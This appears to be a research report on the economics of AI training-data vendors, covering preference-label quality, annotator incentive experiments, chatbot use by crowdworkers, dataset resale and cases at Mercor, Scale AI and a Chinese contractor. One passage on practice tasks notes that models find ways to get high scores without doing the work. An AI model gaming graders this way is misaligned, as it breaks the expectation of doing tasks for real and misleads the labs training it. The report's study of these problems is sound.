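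Unusually high agreement between annotators can be a sign that they are copying a chatbot's verdicts. In *TaP*, AI annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, more often than people did. Peer prediction that accounts for the chatbot's own verdicts can help distinguish agreement due to copying from agreement due to good training.

Timing checks catch people who answer faster than anyone could read, but they can avoid being caught by waiting before they click. The checks may also miss people who rely on AI suggestions. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that showing people an AI model's suggested labels didn't make them faster, but did move their labels towards the model's and make them more confident. The researchers supplied the suggestions openly, so people who secretly paste pairs into a chatbot to save time might behave differently.

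Timing records also judge individual annotators, and the vendor usually collects them. A buyer of a finished dataset may never see them.

### Free samples before purchase

A vendor could let labs inspect part of a dataset before they buy it. Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan (2026), in *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples*, study when sellers would choose to do this. In their model, a buyer wants to estimate a number, and several sellers offer measurements of it with either low or high variance. Each seller commits to how many free samples it will give before it knows how good its data will be for that buyer. The buyer judges quality from how much the samples vary, and may not use them for anything else. It then buys from the seller with the best combination of likely quality and cost.

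When there are few sellers and a large difference between good and bad data, sellers can reach an equilibrium in which none of them offers samples. A seller that offers a sample loses the sale if its data turns out to be bad. If the data turns out to be good, the seller is more likely to win but sells less, because the buyer needs fewer measurements when they are accurate.

With enough sellers, competition reverses this, and the only equilibrium is for every seller to offer as many samples as the rules allow. In simulations with a limit of five samples, offering all five was the only equilibrium found once there were ten sellers. With fewer sellers, everyone still offered five when good and bad data differed little. In intermediate cases, sellers sometimes offered two samples, and for some settings both zero and two were equilibria.

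This model doesn't fully apply to preference labels. A vendor that sells a whole dataset at one price doesn't sell less when the labels turn out to be good, so it has one less reason to refuse free samples. But a few samples reveal very little, since detecting a five-point drop in accuracy takes hundreds of labels. The model also assumes that chance determines quality, so it can't show whether free samples would make a vendor work harder.

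Most importantly, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assume that sellers can't choose which samples to show, but a real vendor could have its best people label the sample. If the dataset is already finished, the lab can prevent this by having the vendor deposit a copy with a third party and then picking pairs from that copy at random, so the vendor can't correct them first. The vendor loses little by giving away 420 of 40,000 pairs, and if the pairs are clear enough to check, the sample shows the average quality of every copy the vendor sells.

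### Trial training runs and held-back payment

A lab can also train one model with the new data and another without it, and compare them. *How Humans Help LLMs* cites research showing that models do worse when their preference labels contain more errors, so carelessness should affect the result. However, both papers on preference annotators point out that this comparison can't be used to judge individual annotators.

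A trial run tests the dataset as a whole, and a dataset's usefulness depends on more than how carefully it was labelled. NVIDIA's reward models beat the best earlier ones by about 10 percentage points, but its labels also covered a wider range of tasks than older datasets did, so the result can't show how much of the gain came from the vendors' care. A fairer test would be to have trusted annotators relabel the same pairs, then compare a model trained on their labels with one trained on the vendors' labels. Even this could miss labels written by a chatbot, since they can train good models. Wang and colleagues say that two older datasets labelled by GPT-4 were better than those with low-quality human labels.

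A lab can give the vendor a reason to label carefully by holding back part of the payment until it knows the results of a trial run. In a hypothetical example, careful labeling costs the vendor an extra $100,000, and the trial succeeds 80% of the time with careful labels and 50% of the time with careless ones. Care then raises the vendor's chance of collecting the held-back money by 30 percentage points, so a single lab has to hold back about $333,000 to make care worthwhile. If four labs buy copies, each needs to hold back only about $83,000, because the vendor risks losing all four payments. But if three of them pay in full on delivery, the fourth has to hold back the whole $333,000, which may be more than the price of its copy.

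A careful vendor would still lose a fifth of the held-back money on average, and would raise its price to make up for it. It would also have to trust the labs not to report false failures to save money, unless a third party ran the test. Nobody seems to have tested held-back payment for preference labels, so it isn't clear how often trial runs would distinguish careful labels from careless ones.

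## Experiments: how annotators respond to pay and how buyers share costs

Bonuses, fines and held-back payments can improve labels only if annotators respond by taking more care. Experiments with paid online workers show that they often do, as long as pay depends on quality and extra care improves the result. Other experiments have tested whether people who all benefit from something will together pay enough for it. They usually pay for some of it, but less than would be best for the group. Almost none of this research used preference labels or studied companies.

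### Higher flat pay

Mason and Watts (2009) had workers on Mechanical Turk sort sets of images, and randomly assigned them to earn 1, 5 or 10 cents per task. Vaughan's survey of crowdsourcing research reports that higher pay got people to do more work but not better work. Afterwards, workers paid 1 cent thought 5 cents would have been fair, those paid 5 cents said 8, and those paid 10 cents said 13. Mason and Watts suggested that the offer had set people's idea of a fair price, so the better-paid workers didn't feel generously treated.

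In a second study, which used word puzzles, the quality of people's work depended more on how much they enjoyed such puzzles than on the rate of pay. People who had to meet a quota did better work for less pay than people who earned a piece rate.

Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, give a simpler reason why flat pay doesn't improve quality. A worker paid a fixed amount per task earns the most by finishing each one at the lowest acceptable standard and starting the next. A vendor that sells copies of a dataset at a list price has much the same incentive, so extra buyers encourage it to produce more datasets rather than better ones.

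### Bonuses for quality

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) reports the most thorough test of quality bonuses. The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents per task and offered some of them another dollar for good work. The table shows how the bonus affected four kinds of task.

| Task | Workers | Condition for the $1 bonus | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
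| Finding 20 typos in an article | 1,000 | Find 75% of the typos that others found | 1.3 more typos found |
| Saying whether 20 pairs of images are identical | 800 invited | Get 80% of pairs right | More pairs right than under any flat payment |
| Copying out handwriting | 220 | Get 90% of words right | No clear effect |
| Writing down speech in heavy accents | 400 | Get 80%, 85% or 90% of words right | No clear effect |

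The bonus helped on the two tasks where people who spent longer did better. Proofreaders found 0.42 more typos for each extra minute they spent. People copying handwriting already got 95% of the words right, which left little to improve. People listening to accented speech got only 75% right, but those who spent longer did no better.

Preference labeling probably includes some tasks where extra time improves accuracy and others where it doesn't. Looking up a doubtful fact can correct an annotator's wrong first impression, but rereading two jokes may not help them judge which is funnier. Ho and colleagues suggest running a small pilot at a fixed rate to see whether slower workers do better. A lab could do this with pairs whose answers it already knows, then pay bonuses only for the kinds of comparison where time helps.

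The size of the bonus also mattered. In a further proofreading experiment, a 5-cent bonus had no effect, while workers found 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar offered. The pass mark mattered less. Workers did about equally well whether they had to find 25% or 75% of the typos that others had found, but a target of 100% brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some people gave up.

These results help explain why earlier experiments seemed to disagree. *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 social and financial schemes on a content analysis task. Four tied pay to performance, and Ho and colleagues report that only one of those did clearly better than ordinary pay. The bonuses added just 3 cents to a base payment of 30 cents, which may have been too little to notice.

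Yin and colleagues paid workers 1 cent per task, plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for clicking a button fast enough or finding all five differences between two pictures. Larger bonuses didn't improve the work. But even the smallest bonus was four times the basic pay, and every group was offered one, so the experiment couldn't show whether people work better with a bonus than without.

Changing the bonus between two tasks did affect scores. When the bonus for the picture task fell from 32 cents to 4, people's scores worsened by 0.76 differences compared with those of people offered 32 cents both times. Raising it from 4 cents to 32 improved scores by 0.30 differences compared with a constant 4 cents. A vendor that moves annotators from a lab's well-paid order to a catalogue dataset with smaller bonuses might therefore get worse work than if it had paid the smaller bonus from the start.

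The one performance scheme that worked for Shaw and colleagues took money away from workers who disagreed with others, which is close to a leave-one-out payment. The experiment tested so many schemes, however, that one could have looked better by chance. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* tested another bonus based on other workers' answers and reports that it raised accuracy by up to 80%. Both results suggest that people can respond to such payments without studying the theory.

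But payments for agreement are safe only if workers don't coordinate. Vaughan describes a project that mapped contacts among 10,354 Mechanical Turk workers. About 13% were in touch with at least one other, mostly through online forums. Interviews with workers in India found that some helped each other complete particular tasks.

### Why flat pay sometimes helps

Ho and colleagues also gave some proofreaders an extra dollar however well they did. These proofreaders found 1.3 more typos than those who got no bonus, the same gain as from the quality bonus. The quality bonus cost less because not everyone earned it. Total pay averaged 97 cents per worker with the quality bonus, compared with $1.50 when everyone got the extra dollar.

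The researchers attribute this to workers' fear of rejection. On Mechanical Turk, a buyer can refuse to pay for bad work, which also damages the worker's record. Higher pay gives workers more to lose. To test this, the researchers promised some workers their basic pay for finding a single typo, and those workers found 1.5 fewer typos if they had no bonus.

Fear of rejection may not fully explain the effect. The reported differences imply that even workers with this promise found about 1.5 more typos when they received the unconditional dollar. Gratitude for an unexpected gift doesn't seem to explain it either. In the image experiment, people who learned about the extra dollar only after accepting the task did no better than people who knew about the higher pay beforehand.

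For a lab, the practical point is that a flat price can encourage care if the lab can still reject the data.

The chance of being caught also seems to matter. Vaughan describes an experiment in which 175 workers rolled a die at home and earned more for higher numbers. They reported an average of 3.91, whereas honest reports would average 3.5. When 232 workers each reported 30 rolls, which made lying easier to spot, the average was 3.57. The two groups took part at different times, so they may not be strictly comparable.

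The closest evidence doesn't suggest that annotators would take more care if they knew that several labs would use their labels. In another experiment that Vaughan describes, workers who thought they were labelling tumour cells to help medical researchers labelled more images than workers who knew nothing about the purpose, but no more accurately. Workers who were told that nobody would keep their labels did worse, so annotators can take less care when a project seems pointless.

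### How many people use a chatbot instead

All of these pay experiments predate ChatGPT. A worker today can respond to a bonus by asking a chatbot, and several studies have tried to measure how many do.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early attempt to estimate how often crowd workers use chatbots. In June 2023, they paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 for each summary of a medical abstract. They trained a detector on summaries written by people before ChatGPT existed and summaries they generated with ChatGPT, then applied it to the workers' 46 summaries. It classified between 33% and 46% as machine-written, depending on the confidence threshold. Because the sample was small, the plausible range for the lower estimate is 20% to 45%. The researchers also deliberately chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a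 chatbot.

More recent estimates of chatbot use vary widely between recruitment platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 participants about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They suspected chatbot use if a participant copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted text into every written answer, or admitted using AI. By this measure, 8% of participants in the basic survey on Prolific used a chatbot, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Both groups had approval ratings above 98%.

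Chatbot use on Prolific might be higher than this suggests. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. Xu and Malkin's method could also miss people who used other tools, such as browser extensions.

Preventing one form of cheating can lead to another. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using a chatbot, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation. On Prolific, the number of suspected AI users fell from four in 50 to none when participants were asked not to use AI, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

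Suspected chatbot users also did worse on a multiple-choice question that checked whether they had read the text. Only 67% got it right, compared with 91% of the others, even though every chatbot Xu and Malkin tried answered it correctly. The researchers think some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly. An annotator asked to choose an answer and justify it could do the same, so a fluent justification may accompany a random label. However, 41 of the 46 suspected users were on Mechanical Turk, compared with only eight of the 153 other participants, so the gap may have more to do with the marketplace than with chatbots.

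None of these studies measured chatbot use in preference labelling or among annotators who work for a vendor. Copying and pasting is also a weaker sign of it in preference labelling, because an annotator only has to click the response the chatbot chose. Still, the gap between the two marketplaces suggests that a vendor's recruiting could affect label quality more than any bonus.

### When several people pay one agent

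Experiments on common agency, where several parties pay one agent, are much rarer. Kirchsteiger and Prat (2001), in *Inefficient Equilibria in Lobbying*, studied a game in which payers offer money for different options and the agent then picks one. Earlier theory had focused on equilibria in which each payer's offers reflect how much it values every option. These equilibria lead to the option that is best for the group as a whole. Kirchsteiger and Prat described another kind of equilibrium, in which each payer offers money for only one option, and their experiment strongly supported it.

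An invented example shows how this could hurt shared quality. A vendor can tune its guidelines to lab A's preferred style, tune them to lab B's, or spend the time on checking facts:

| | Value to lab A | Value to lab B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's style | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |
| Lab B's style | $0 | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Fact-checking | $0.7 million | $0.7 million | $1.4 million |

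Suppose each lab offers $0.9 million for its own style and nothing for fact-checking, and the vendor chooses lab A's style. Neither lab can gain by changing its offer alone, because it would have to pay at least $0.9 million to get fact-checking that is worth only $0.7 million to it. Fact-checking would still be better for the two labs together.

This problem could arise even if the labs could see everything the vendor did. The agent's choice was visible in the experiment, so the results provide little evidence about hidden effort, but they give reason to doubt that separate buyers will naturally find the best set of offers.

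### When people share the cost of a public good

Public-goods experiments provide far more evidence on free-riding. In a common version, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared pool. Each token in the pool pays 0.4 tokens to every player. The group gets back 1.6 tokens for each one contributed, but the contributor gets only 0.4, so a player who cares only about money contributes nothing.

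Ledyard's 1995 survey of public goods experiments found that people typically start by contributing 40–60% of the amount that would be best for the group, then contribute less as they repeat the game.

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) let players spend their own money to reduce the earnings of others. This raised average contributions from about 19% of players' tokens to 58% when groups changed every round, and from about 38% to 85% when groups stayed together.

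People also cooperate more when they can talk to each other, even when nobody can enforce a promise. Balliet (2010) combined the results of many experiments on social dilemmas and found that communication increased cooperation by about one standard deviation. Face-to-face discussion had a much larger effect than written messages.

Group size seems to matter less than each player's return on a contribution. Isaac and Walker (1988) compared groups of four and ten, and found that people contributed much more when their own return on each token was higher. For a given return, the larger groups didn't contribute less. This is somewhat reassuring about resale, because selling a copy to another lab doesn't make the data less accurate for the first. But rivalry does lower the return. If four labs each lost a tenth of what each rival gained, each lab's return on a token would fall from 0.4 to 0.28.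 So the experiments give more reason to worry about selling to close competitors than about selling to many labs.

Contributions to the pool resemble inspections, complaints and bonuses, which each lab can leave to the others. The game is a poor match for the purchase itself, because a lab has to pay to get its copy.

The players were also mostly students risking small sums. Some probably contributed out of generosity or punished others out of anger, and a company's purchasing department may do neither. But a few large labs that buy from the same vendors for years have more reason to protect a working arrangement than strangers who play ten rounds. The labs can't take money from one that doesn't contribute, but they could leave it out of the next joint inspection. Talking would be harder for rival labs than for students in an experiment, because the labs would have to consider competition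 law first.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to vary how many buyers receive the same dataset and then measure how carefully its producers worked. Such an experiment would have to separate the effect of the number of buyers from the effect of the money earned, because selling more copies usually changes both.

Small teams could act as vendors, labelling pairs of answers and deciding how much to spend on checking. Other participants could act as labs, earning more when their labels were more accurate. They could pay to inspect the data and could refuse to buy from the same team in the next round. The experimenters would compare three arrangements:

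| | Price per copy | Vendor's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer | $60 | $60 |
| Three buyers, same revenue | $20 | $60 |
| Three buyers, same price | $60 | $180 |

Comparing the first two rows would show the effect of having more buyers, and comparing the last two would show the effect of more money. Teams would need to know their arrangement before they started. Running all three arrangements twice, once with fixed prices and once with pay that depends on accuracy, would test whether contracts that reward quality have the effect the theory predicts.

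The experimenters would measure accuracy with golden questions, which are pairs on which a large majority of people are known to agree. Suppose each team labels 200 such pairs, typical accuracy is around 80%, and teams' true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The experiment would then need about 46 teams in each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two arrangements at the 5% significance level. Six combinations of arrangement and payment would require 276 teams. Having each team label thousands of pairs would reduce the number per arrangement only to about 41, because most of the variation is between teams.

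A large vendor could run a more realistic version on its own projects. Before work began, it would randomly assign each batch to exclusive or shared sale and tell the managers who check the batches which type each one was. Outside annotators who didn't know the assignments would then relabel a random sample from each batch. The managers would have to believe that their bonuses and future orders depended on the buyers' reactions, or the experiment would test only whether the word "shared" changes how they work.

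## What vendors sell to one lab and what they sell to several

Vendors sell some datasets to several labs and charge much less per copy when they do. But most of the evidence concerns automatically graded practice tasks, which labs use alongside human feedback. The limited evidence on preference labels suggests that vendors fill a separate order for each lab.

### The price of being the only buyer

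The people Barber and Denain interviewed said that vendors sell practice tasks both exclusively to one lab and non-exclusively to several. Two founders of such vendors independently estimated that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter.

At those prices, a vendor needs four or five shared buyers to match the revenue from one exclusive buyer. Suppose a set of tasks costs $300,000 to produce, and the vendor can charge $450,000 for exclusive use or $100,000 for a shared copy:

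| Buyers | Revenue | Profit | Profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 exclusive | $450,000 | $150,000 | 33% |
| 3 shared | $300,000 | $0 | 0% |
| 4 shared | $400,000 | $100,000 | 25% |
| 5 shared | $500,000 | $200,000 | 40% |
| 7 shared | $700,000 | $400,000 | 57% |

Many vendors could not find five buyers. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes more than 35 young companies that build reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated workplaces where models attempt tasks. Almost all have fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers, and most sell under exclusive contracts. At the founders' prices, selling exclusively is more profitable for them.

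The premium also weakens the argument that resale can fund effort on quality that no single lab would pay for. In this example, one exclusive buyer pays as much as four or five shared buyers, so a vendor with three shared buyers has $150,000 less to spend than it would from an exclusive sale. The exclusive buyer also has more reason to check the data, because a $10,000 inspection adds about 2% to its bill, compared with 10% for a lab buying a shared copy.

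Two founders' estimates are weak evidence, and the premium may partly cover higher production costs, since a lab that wants tasks to itself probably also chooses their subject and format. Rivalry between two labs wouldn't explain such a large premium. In the two-lab model of Bonatti and colleagues, exclusive use is worth 1 + α times as much as a shared copy, which is less than double if α is below 1. Vendors may instead be charging for the sales they give up. If so, a vendor that accepts four or five times the shared price doesn't expect to find more than four or five shared buyers.

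None of these prices are for preference labels. The premium for those could be higher because they reveal more about a lab's plans, or close to zero if no other lab wants them.

### Several orders for one dataset

Mercor, which hires lawyers, doctors and other professionals to produce training data, also sells both exclusive and shared datasets. In Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a feature on the data trade, Mercor vice president Chirag Mahapatra explains that labs and vendors design some datasets together for one lab's exclusive use. He says vendors can deliver others to several labs if their agreements allow it, and the orders together then cover the cost of the experts' time, the software and the review.

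Mahapatra describes who covers the cost, but doesn't show that Mercor reviews its shared datasets more carefully than its exclusive ones. Mahapatra also doesn't say whether any of the shared datasets contain preference labels.

A vendor can't easily sell the same material to the same lab twice. According to Huxiu, a lab that buys 100,000 examples may rework them into 300,000, so a vendor that has covered one branch of law has to move on to another. Alternatively, it can offer the data it has already produced to a different lab.

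Mercor's finances suggest why that would be attractive. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) summarises a report by The Information on one of Mercor's financial documents. Mercor earned $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026 and paid about two-thirds of its revenue to the people who did the work. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of production, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor expects 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, which it attributes to growth and a different mix of business. In the example above, a vendor could raise its gross margin from 33% to 57% by replacing one exclusive buyer with seven shared ones, though the reported figures don't show that Mercor plans to do this.

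Losing a customer may not hurt a vendor much when demand is growing fast, even if it has few big customers, because it can move its experts to another lab's order. About 91% of Mercor's revenue came from companies that build large general-purpose models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a data theft in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, but Mercor's monthly revenue in June was still equivalent to $2 billion a year. One founder told Barber and Denain that the only limit on their company's revenue was how quickly it could produce tasks of the required quality.

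That changes the comparison in the reputation model. When a busy vendor loses a customer for custom data, it can move the staff to other work, but losing the buyer of a copy frees no staff, so the vendor loses the full price of the next copy. During a boom, a vendor could therefore lose more profit when a buyer of shared data paying $100,000 leaves than when an exclusive buyer paying $450,000 does. Once demand slows and staff have nothing else to do, the exclusive buyer again matters more.

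### Why tasks are easier to resell than preference labels

A preference label compares two specific answers, and in a custom order these often come from a model that the lab hasn't released. Selling the labels to a competitor would reveal what the new model can do and which weaknesses the lab is trying to fix. The lab also supplied the answers, and perhaps the prompts and guidelines, so the vendor would probably need its permission, which the lab has good reason to refuse. Secrecy matters less once the model is public, but by then the lab may be training its successor, and the labels will have lost some of their value to everyone.

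A practice task consists of a prompt and a grader, often with a simulated program to work in, such as a copy of a spreadsheet. It doesn't include answers from any model. Each lab runs its own model on the task and the grader scores the result, so the feedback is always about the buyer's own model, even if the vendor built the task years earlier for someone else. Kourabi and Patel report that labs buy copies of websites for about $20,000 each and reuse them to train later models.

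A task has to be the right difficulty for the model. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task and shift the model towards the better ones, so the model learns nothing if the attempts all fail or all succeed. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A lab might drop a task once its model succeeds about 70% of the time. A weaker model could still learn from that task, so a vendor can sell it to a lab that is further behind.

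The same reasoning extends to the other things vendors make:

| Product | Can another lab use it? | What it could reveal about the first lab |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on a lab's unreleased answers | Yes, but less effectively | The model's abilities and weaknesses |
| Labels on public models' answers | Yes, but less effectively | Little, unless the lab wrote the prompts |
| Prompts and rubrics | Yes, with its own model's answers | What the lab is working on and what it considers good |
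| Demonstrations written by experts | Yes | Which skills the lab wants to improve |
| Tasks with automatic grading | Yes, if the difficulty is right | Which skills the lab wants to improve |

Demonstrations, which are worked examples for a model to imitate, may sell especially well to labs that are behind. One founder told Barber and Denain that these labs tend to prefer demonstrations because demonstrations are easier to add to training than large-scale reinforcement learning.

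Poor quality is also easier to notice in tasks than in preference labels. The main complaint about bad tasks is that models find ways to get a high score without doing the work, and a lab can see this by reading what its model did. Labs also have a strong reason to check. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that labs spend about $2,400 on computing for each task, while most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. If five labs train on the same worthless task, they waste about $12,000 of computing between them. Labs can't spot careless preference labels by reading what a model did, so vendors might not take good care over shared labels even if they do over shared tasks.

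One vendor can hold preference labels for many labs without sharing them between the labs. ajing (2026), drawing on published accounts of the theft from Mercor, lists preference annotations and rubrics made for OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Google DeepMind among the stolen material. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, writes that it was unclear how much annotated data had leaked. If ajing's list is right, six competitors used the same vendor, but each wanted labels made for it.

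Theft can end exclusivity even when the vendor keeps its promises. The thieves who took Mercor's data allegedly asked $1 million for non-exclusive use of it, less than the $1.5 million Mercor was paying its contractors every day. Kannegieter asks why anyone would invest in high-quality custom datasets if companies that paid nothing toward making them can get them this way. A lab that expects leaks will pay less for exclusive use, which leaves the vendor less money for careful work.

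### Who has the right to sell a copy

Contracts between vendors and labs are mostly private, so outsiders rarely know who owns a particular set of labels. Mahapatra's account suggests that the parties settle ownership separately for each dataset. In the purchase Interconnects imagines, the buyer had to ask for a ban on reselling prompts, so a lab probably can't assume it has this protection.

A company also needs rights from the people who do the work. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) describes platforms run by Alibaba and ByteDance that pay professionals 100 to 500 yuan (roughly $14 to $70) per task and keep broad rights to reuse the results commercially. These terms are between the professionals and the platforms, so they don't show what a separate vendor agrees with a lab.

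An expert who is paid once per task earns the same whether one lab or ten use the work, so the extra money from resale goes to the vendor. Resale can make the expert more careful only if the vendor spends some of that money on bonuses for quality or on better training and checking. Experiments on crowd workers suggest that a higher flat rate might not be enough.

### Chinese labs as additional customers

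American vendors' sales to Chinese labs are the best-documented case of competitors using the same suppliers. Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, an average of about $83 million per lab. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the estimate came from two entrepreneurs who had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, and that it covers data labelling in general. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) estimates that the leading labs each spend roughly $1 billion a year on annotation.

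In November 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine vendors, including Mercor, Surge AI and Turing, to work for Chinese labs, though the strength of the evidence varied. Data it reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Palazzolo also names Appen as a supplier in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge AI sold environments to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the environments did much to improve the labs' models.

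A vendor with customers in both countries may still make separate data for each. Forbes described standardised datasets that vendors can offer to several buyers, and ChinaTalk said that vendors may adapt or reuse environments. Both descriptions are consistent with resale, but neither identifies a dataset that two named labs both bought.

*The $500M Side Door*, a Roko's Basilisk newsletter article based partly on the Forbes report, goes further. It says vendors build datasets for one lab and then resell them at the best margins they make, but it gives no source. It also says vendors learn to write good tasks and grading rules on custom projects for OpenAI or Anthropic, then use that experience to make a standard package for other buyers. This second practice is easier to believe, since a vendor can do it without copying anyone's order. It would also help quality, because later buyers benefit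 from what the demanding first customer taught the vendor. However, the first customer never sees the standard package, so can't catch mistakes in it.

Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, which compete with Mercor for customers, criticised it for selling training data to Chinese customers. The headline mentions an accusation of selling data belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy those companies' models. Because the criticism comes from competitors, it is weak evidence that Mercor resold data another lab had ordered.

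Vendors vary widely in how much they would lose by disappointing their Chinese customers. Roko's Basilisk reports that these customers provided about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which would be roughly $6–8 million, and at least $50 million in recurring revenue for a smaller vendor, AfterQuery. Mercor could lose all of its Chinese customers with little effect on its total revenue. American and Chinese labs probably don't tell each other about their experiences with vendors, so if one side found careless work, the other might never hear about it.

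These sales may not continue. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that US policymakers can use existing law to stop them. A ban would remove some of the buyers who share the cost of standard datasets. If the vendor in the pricing example went from five buyers to three, it would lose its whole $200,000 profit and have to raise its price, cut its costs or sell exclusively.

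### Why labs left Scale AI

For years, competing labs bought from Scale AI knowing it also worked for their rivals. Its revenue exceeded $1.4 billion in 2024, according to Kourabi and Patel. In 2025 Meta, which builds its own models, invested in Scale AI at a valuation of more than $29 billion. Several labs then largely stopped using Scale AI to keep Meta from learning which data they most wanted. Reuters reported that Google, Scale AI's largest customer, planned to leave. In *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, Buteau concludes from this that a vendor's neutrality has become part of what it sells.

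The labs left Scale AI because of concerns about who might see their data. There is no sign that a decline in label quality drove them away, and Scale AI did not have to resell anything to lose them. If labs will leave because a rival might see their orders, a vendor that sold one lab's custom labels to another would be taking an enormous risk. That risk is probably the strongest reason to think such resale is rare. It is much smaller for datasets that a vendor produces at its own expense, since those do not reveal any customer's plans.

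The departures also show how quickly labs can punish a vendor when they all learn of a problem at once. Meta's investment was public, so no lab had to inspect anything or rely on a competitor's warning. Careless labelling is less likely to become widely known, so a vendor could guard its customers' secrets closely and still save money by checking their labels less.

Some labs are responding by doing more of the work themselves. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human data team to rely less on outside vendors, and that xAI has hired its own annotators from the start. Barber and Denain's interviewees cited confidentiality and vendors' margins among the reasons for such moves. A lab with its own team can watch the annotators more closely and doesn't have to worry about a vendor reselling the data, but it pays the full cost of quality.

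## Industry record: quality failures and how buyers found them

Vendors and their subcontractors have sometimes delivered poorly done work. The two best-documented failures, one American and one Chinese, involved orders for a single lab, so resale didn't cause them. In a third case, faults remained for 18 months in a public test set that many labs used. Journalists write about scandals more often than about careful work, so these cases can't show how common poor quality is.

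### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

Google paid Scale AI for a programme called Bulba Experts, in which specialists would help train Google's AI systems. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises what the business magazine Inc. found in internal documents about the programme. Between March 2023 and April 2024, freelancers submitted large amounts of gibberish, false information and reasoning copied from a chatbot, and many of them still got paid.

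Scale AI found these freelancers through its own platforms, Remotasks and Outlier. Clients sometimes required people with particular degrees, but a former manager who reviewed the work told Inc. that nobody verified the degrees. The manager also recalled that the team assigning workers once sent over 800 spammers, who filled all the tasks with junk. Reviewers couldn't keep up, and some of the people they caught came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

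The countermeasures were crude. Scale AI's memos called for refusing or removing workers from countries including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela, which would also have shut out careful workers there. Supervisors were advised to run entries through ZeroGPT, a tool for detecting chatbot text. Scale AI also kept lists that marked workers as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and banned some people by mistake, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*.

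A Scale AI spokesperson told Inc. that the story contained many inaccuracies, and that the company had clear safeguards to remove spam before anything went to customers. Both accounts could be partly true, since reviewers can remove a lot of spam and still miss some. Without figures from Google, outsiders can't tell how much spam reached it.

The spam mainly shows moral hazard among the freelancers. The unverified degrees are better evidence about the vendor, because checking a degree is much easier than judging an expert's answer. Even so, Scale AI may have skipped the checks because it was growing chaotically rather than to save money. In 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷*, a Scale AI researcher describes a trade-off that all vendors face between full-time staff, who are more capable, and a crowd of freelancers, which a vendor can expand or redirect more quickly but whose individual quality is harder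 to guarantee.

Google was Scale AI's largest customer by 2025, so the prospect of losing its business should have given Scale AI a strong reason to take care. The spam doesn't seem to have ended the relationship, because Google's reported plan to leave followed Meta's investment. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reports that OpenAI had begun to reduce its use of Scale AI before that investment, but this doesn't show that OpenAI was unhappy with the quality.

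### A Chinese order that passed through four sets of hands

A leading Beijing lab ordered 100,000 question-and-answer items on law, medicine and programming for 5 million yuan (about $700,000), or 50 yuan each. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), relying on another Chinese outlet's reporting, gives the price at each step:

| | Receives per item | Keeps per item |
|---|---|---|
| Main contractor | 50 yuan | 20 yuan |
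| Subcontractors in regional data parks | 30 yuan | 15–18 yuan |
| Campus agents and organisers of part-time workers | 12–15 yuan | 9–13.5 yuan |
| Students doing the work | 1.5–3 yuan | 1.5–3 yuan |

Only 3–6% of the lab's money reached the people doing the work. A student who spent ten minutes on each item would have earned 9 to 18 yuan (roughly $1.30 to $2.50) an hour. The items required professional knowledge, so these students might have answered poorly even if they had tried hard.

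Large labs can usually check only 3–5% of the items they receive. According to Z Finance, contractors therefore prepared the first 5% with great care and used scripts to fill in the other 95%.

The lab could have caught this without checking more items by sampling at random from the whole delivery. If it had picked three items that way, the chance of all three coming from the careful 5% would have been 1 in 8,000. The trick works only when the lab takes its sample from the start of the file or lets the contractor choose it. A random check of 3,000 preference labels would also easily expose an order in which 95% of the labels were coin flips.

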